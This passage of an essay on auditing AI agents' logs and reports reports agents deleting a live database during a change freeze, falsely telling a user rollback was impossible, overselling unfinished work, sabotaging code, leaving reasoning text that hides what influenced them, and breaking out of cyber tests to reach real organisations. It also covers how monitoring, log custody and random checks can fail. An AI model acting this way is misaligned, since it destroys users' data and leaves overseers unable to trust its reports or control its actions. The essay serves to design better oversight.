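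The agent's report has the same weakness as a truck driver's paper log, because both come from the party being checked. The action log is more like the engine data in an ELD.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of an online community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). On the ninth day he found it had deleted a live company database during a freeze on all changes, Tom's Hardware reported.

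The agent then falsely told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore the database and that every earlier version was gone. Lemkin wrote in a post, reprinted by LatestLY, that the rollback had worked. According to Fortune (2025), he suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. Aviation law would treat the two cases differently, since only a person who knows a statement is untrue can falsify a record. Either way, a user who believed the agent would have given up on the data.

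The agent also called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked", according to SFist (2025). These statements are poor evidence of the cause, because the model wrote them after the event in answer to Lemkin's questions, and a language model can write a plausible explanation without any record of what led to its earlier action. An action log could have shown the deletion command, the agent's instructions at the time, and whether it had tried a rollback before declaring one impossible.

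Most of these details come from Lemkin's posts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and offered a refund. The company began separating test databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and worked on a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes limit the damage an agent can do but do not make its reports more accurate.

### Misreported work in 2026

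Agents have become far more capable since then, but users still find that they overstate their results. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes agents that do sloppy work and oversell it. The post draws on the researcher's own use, mainly of Anthropic's Claude models, and on other users' impressions. Some of those users found the problem milder in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

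The researcher often gives agents long, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, and warns that this probably makes the problem more common and more visible. The post is therefore weak evidence about routine jobs such as paying invoices. But people depend most on an agent's own report when they can't easily check the work, so overselling does the most harm on tasks like the researcher's.

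*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, presents case studies in which leading models acting as agents sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled their work or data. Case studies can show that a model is capable of such behaviour, but not how often it occurs. In trucking, by contrast, the NTSB counted the share of log pages that were false at two companies after crashes.

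### What reasoning text leaves out

Reasoning text seems to show why an agent took an action, which an action log cannot show. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far readers can rely on reasoning text in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

Chen and colleagues gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning text mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

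In another experiment, they trained models on questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned full marks. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most versions of the experiment their reasoning text mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

Suppose something improper influences 100 of an agent's 1,000 decisions, and the reasoning text reveals it in 25% of those cases, or 25 decisions. The other 75 look the same as the 900 proper decisions. If a reviewer reads the text behind one decision and finds nothing wrong, the chance that the decision was improper falls only from 10% to 7.7% (75 ÷ 975).

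Text that does reveal a problem is much more useful. If the same improper influence affected ten decisions, and the text for each had an independent 25% chance of revealing it, there would be about a 94% chance that at least one text did. But copies of one model may all leave out the same thing, in which case ten texts would be little better than one.

These experiments used older models and multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer without writing much reasoning, but an agent on a long job may have to work out its plan in its reasoning text. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their reasoning text and logs.

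Training could make reasoning text less informative. If a developer's grading system scores the text, a model can learn to write whatever scores well, regardless of what it then does. *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on a report that Anthropic published in August 2026, says the company disclosed considerable grading pressure on reasoning text. A regulator that wanted to use reasoning text as evidence would therefore need to know how the developer had trained the model.

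### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Outsiders often have to judge a company's summary of its records instead of the records themselves. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic assessed the danger from misaligned models, meaning models that act on goals their developers did not intend. It raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two new models explains that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

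Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that judgement for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

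This makes the agreement less reassuring. If the risk is low because models have limited abilities, it may not stay low when the company trains a more capable one.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version included examples, missing from the public one, that made the company's monitoring look weaker. The reviewers still relied on Anthropic to choose and describe the evidence, much as the specialists who approved Southwest's used aircraft had relied on the airline's summaries.

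Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented. Even an unused veto is a problem, because readers cannot tell from one published review whether a company has blocked others.

METR had found gaps in Anthropic's evidence before. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that the company's assessment had missed some misaligned behaviour. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of catastrophe from AI automating research. But it also found the evidence for this inadequate, which was the more important finding.

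METR has since gained much more access. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic could not veto the publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early result of this access, gives METR's main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep other developers from using the information to speed up their work. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore now have to trust METR's judgement rather than Anthropic's alone.

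### The Gujarat experiment

Anthropic chose to give METR access. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies can no longer choose who audits them.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Under the rules, auditors could lose their certification over an inaccurate report and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so it could shop around for a favourable report. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

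Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, whatever the result.
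- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, typically about ten days later and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated measurements at a sample of these plants too, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under the two systems. In the table, "just below the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit.

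| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors often reported plants' readings as just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the colleges found.

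Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

A separate survey of 408 plants, about six months after the last audits, found that average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants.) Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which gave plants slightly above it less reason to spend money on cleaning up.

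The pollution result is less certain than the result on honesty. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped them, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers had good reason to believe the high readings were real, including those plants' earlier violations.

The experiment also cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all four. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, a plant that can still choose its auditor will look for a lenient one even if someone repeats the measurements.

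A regulator could try four checks on the logs of AI agents: keeping a copy outside the operator's control, comparing logs with other parties' records, re-examining a random sample of jobs, and punishing false or missing records. The Gujarat results are mainly evidence about random re-examination and penalties. Recent AI incidents provide some evidence about keeping outside copies and comparing records.

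### Keeping logs outside the operator

In one case, an outside body, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), held the logs from the start. AISI tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Because AISI had run the tests, it could examine the logs and publish a report without waiting for Anthropic to disclose anything. In October both organisations published further analyses, which gave readers two accounts of the same runs.

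AISI was separate from the developer, but it operated the model and had deliberately given it internet access, so it had its own interest in how people interpreted the logs. A regulator that wanted a neutral custodian for the logs would need a third organisation.

Preparing logs for an outsider can also uncover mistakes before the outsider reads them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of a model's runs) from tests where it thought the model could have reached the internet. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

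The comparison with trucks and factories fails if an agent can write to its own log. A truck's engine cannot edit an ELD record, but a company may give an agent broad permission to manage the servers that store its logs. An outside copy would then preserve only what the agent had left in the log. Rein argues that companies should protect logging systems as critical security infrastructure. At a minimum, the agent should have no permission to change its log, and the log should be tamper-evident.

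A custodian also can't preserve records it never receives. thezvi lists a case in which Anthropic let unmonitored agents use sensitive resources. Such agents may still leave logs, but an operator that doesn't keep track of all its agents may not know which logs to send to the custodian.

### Comparing logs with other parties' records

Cross-checks worked well in the earlier cases because the people consulted had no part in the deception. An airline exposed AOG Technics by asking an engine maker about one certificate, and investigators exposed Triton's invented co-driver partly by calling the man whose name the driver had given.

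Banks and suppliers hold similar evidence about the agents that deal with them. The number of agent actions is less of an obstacle for computers than for human auditors, because a computer can compare a million payments with a bank's records and find the few that do not match.

The cybersecurity incidents show that a counterparty may not know it has anything to report. Anthropic found them by searching its own transcripts and then notified the organisations concerned. An organisation's server might record a visit but not that the visitor was an AI agent, which would make it hard for a regulator to match the record to an agent's log. The agent identifiers that Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed would help if agents used them.

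No outside record exists when an agent only rewrites a company's software or sorts its files. Agents may also deal mostly with other agents from the same operator. If one agent places an order and a copy of the same model approves it, their logs could match because both made the same mistake. The matching logs would then be little better evidence than the matching papers Zamora forged for AOG's parts.

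### Re-examining a random sample

The Gujarat evidence supports random checks most strongly, although they were only one part of the reform there. If each reading had an independent 20% chance of being remeasured, an auditor who falsified 15 readings would have about a 3.5% chance that none of them would be checked. False readings were common under the old rules, so even a small sample would have revealed the problem.

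Serious incidents with AI agents are much rarer. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. If each of the four incidents involved one transcript, a random 1% sample, or about 4.8 million transcripts, would have only about a 4% chance of including any of them.

Anthropic searched in two stages instead. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, and Claude then reviewed them. Human reviewers spending two minutes on each transcript would have needed about 307,000 hours, or a year's work for about 150 people. The search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked. But incidents that earlier searches had found may be easier to detect than the ones they missed, and a Claude model that reviews other Claude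 models may miss the same things they do.

When agents are copies of the same model, a random sample can be more useful for finding common faults, such as reporting tests they have not run. A fault in one copy is a good reason to look for it in all the others, while Gujarat's regulator had to learn about dozens of audit firms separately.

The re-examination must also collect new evidence, as Gujarat's colleges did when they took fresh samples from the same chimneys and drains. A reviewer who rereads an agent's log learns only what the log contains. It would be better to run the software tests again, count the records in the database or ask the bank what it paid. These checks have to happen soon after the job, before another agent changes the same files.

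Surprise mattered in Gujarat because plants knew when their auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. AI models can also often recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this recognition appeared to shape a choice the model made in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. Sampling completed real jobs therefore adds evidence that tests alone can't provide.

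Gujarat's auditors also had clear limits to measure against, such as 150 milligrams of soot and dust per cubic metre of air. An auditor can similarly check whether an agent paid the right amount, but it is much harder to audit whether a company's agents are safe overall. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

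### Punishing false or missing records

When auditors in Gujarat began to earn more for accuracy, the pollution levels they reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with levels reported under the old rules. The researchers did not randomise when the bonus began, so something else could have caused the jump, but its timing closely matched the start of the bonus.

The reform did much less to reduce missing reports. In each of the two years, about 30% of plants under the new rules filed no audit, roughly the same share as before the experiment. The regulator had the power to close these plants or cut off their water and electricity. Some had shut down or argued that the rule did not apply to them, but others risked the penalty. As with truck logs, a regulator would need to punish missing agent logs as well as false ones.

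An AI agent does not pay fines, so any penalty must fall on a company or a person. Penalizing a company works if it altered the log itself, as Triton appears to have done, but is harder if the agent wrote a false report and the company believed it. Prosecutors in the SabreTech case failed to prove that people who signed false work cards had acted knowingly, and a company could similarly argue that it did not know its agent's report was false. A law could avoid this problem by requiring companies to keep a log of their agents' actions and check a sample of the agents' reports, and by punishing companies that did neither.

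Penalties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If each discovery had brought a heavy fine, Anthropic would have had less reason to widen its search after the fourth incident. Lower fines for prompt disclosure would help, but a regulator should verify what a company discloses, because Southwest gave a false assurance about its uninspected aircraft.

Developers can train agents to report accurately by rewarding accurate reports and penalising false ones. The Gujarat bonus worked this way for human auditors, but it depended on someone else repeating the auditor's measurements. If a developer scored reports only on how complete and convincing they looked, training could teach the agent to write convincing reports about unfinished work. To reward accuracy, the developer would have to compare each report with the action log or the finished work.
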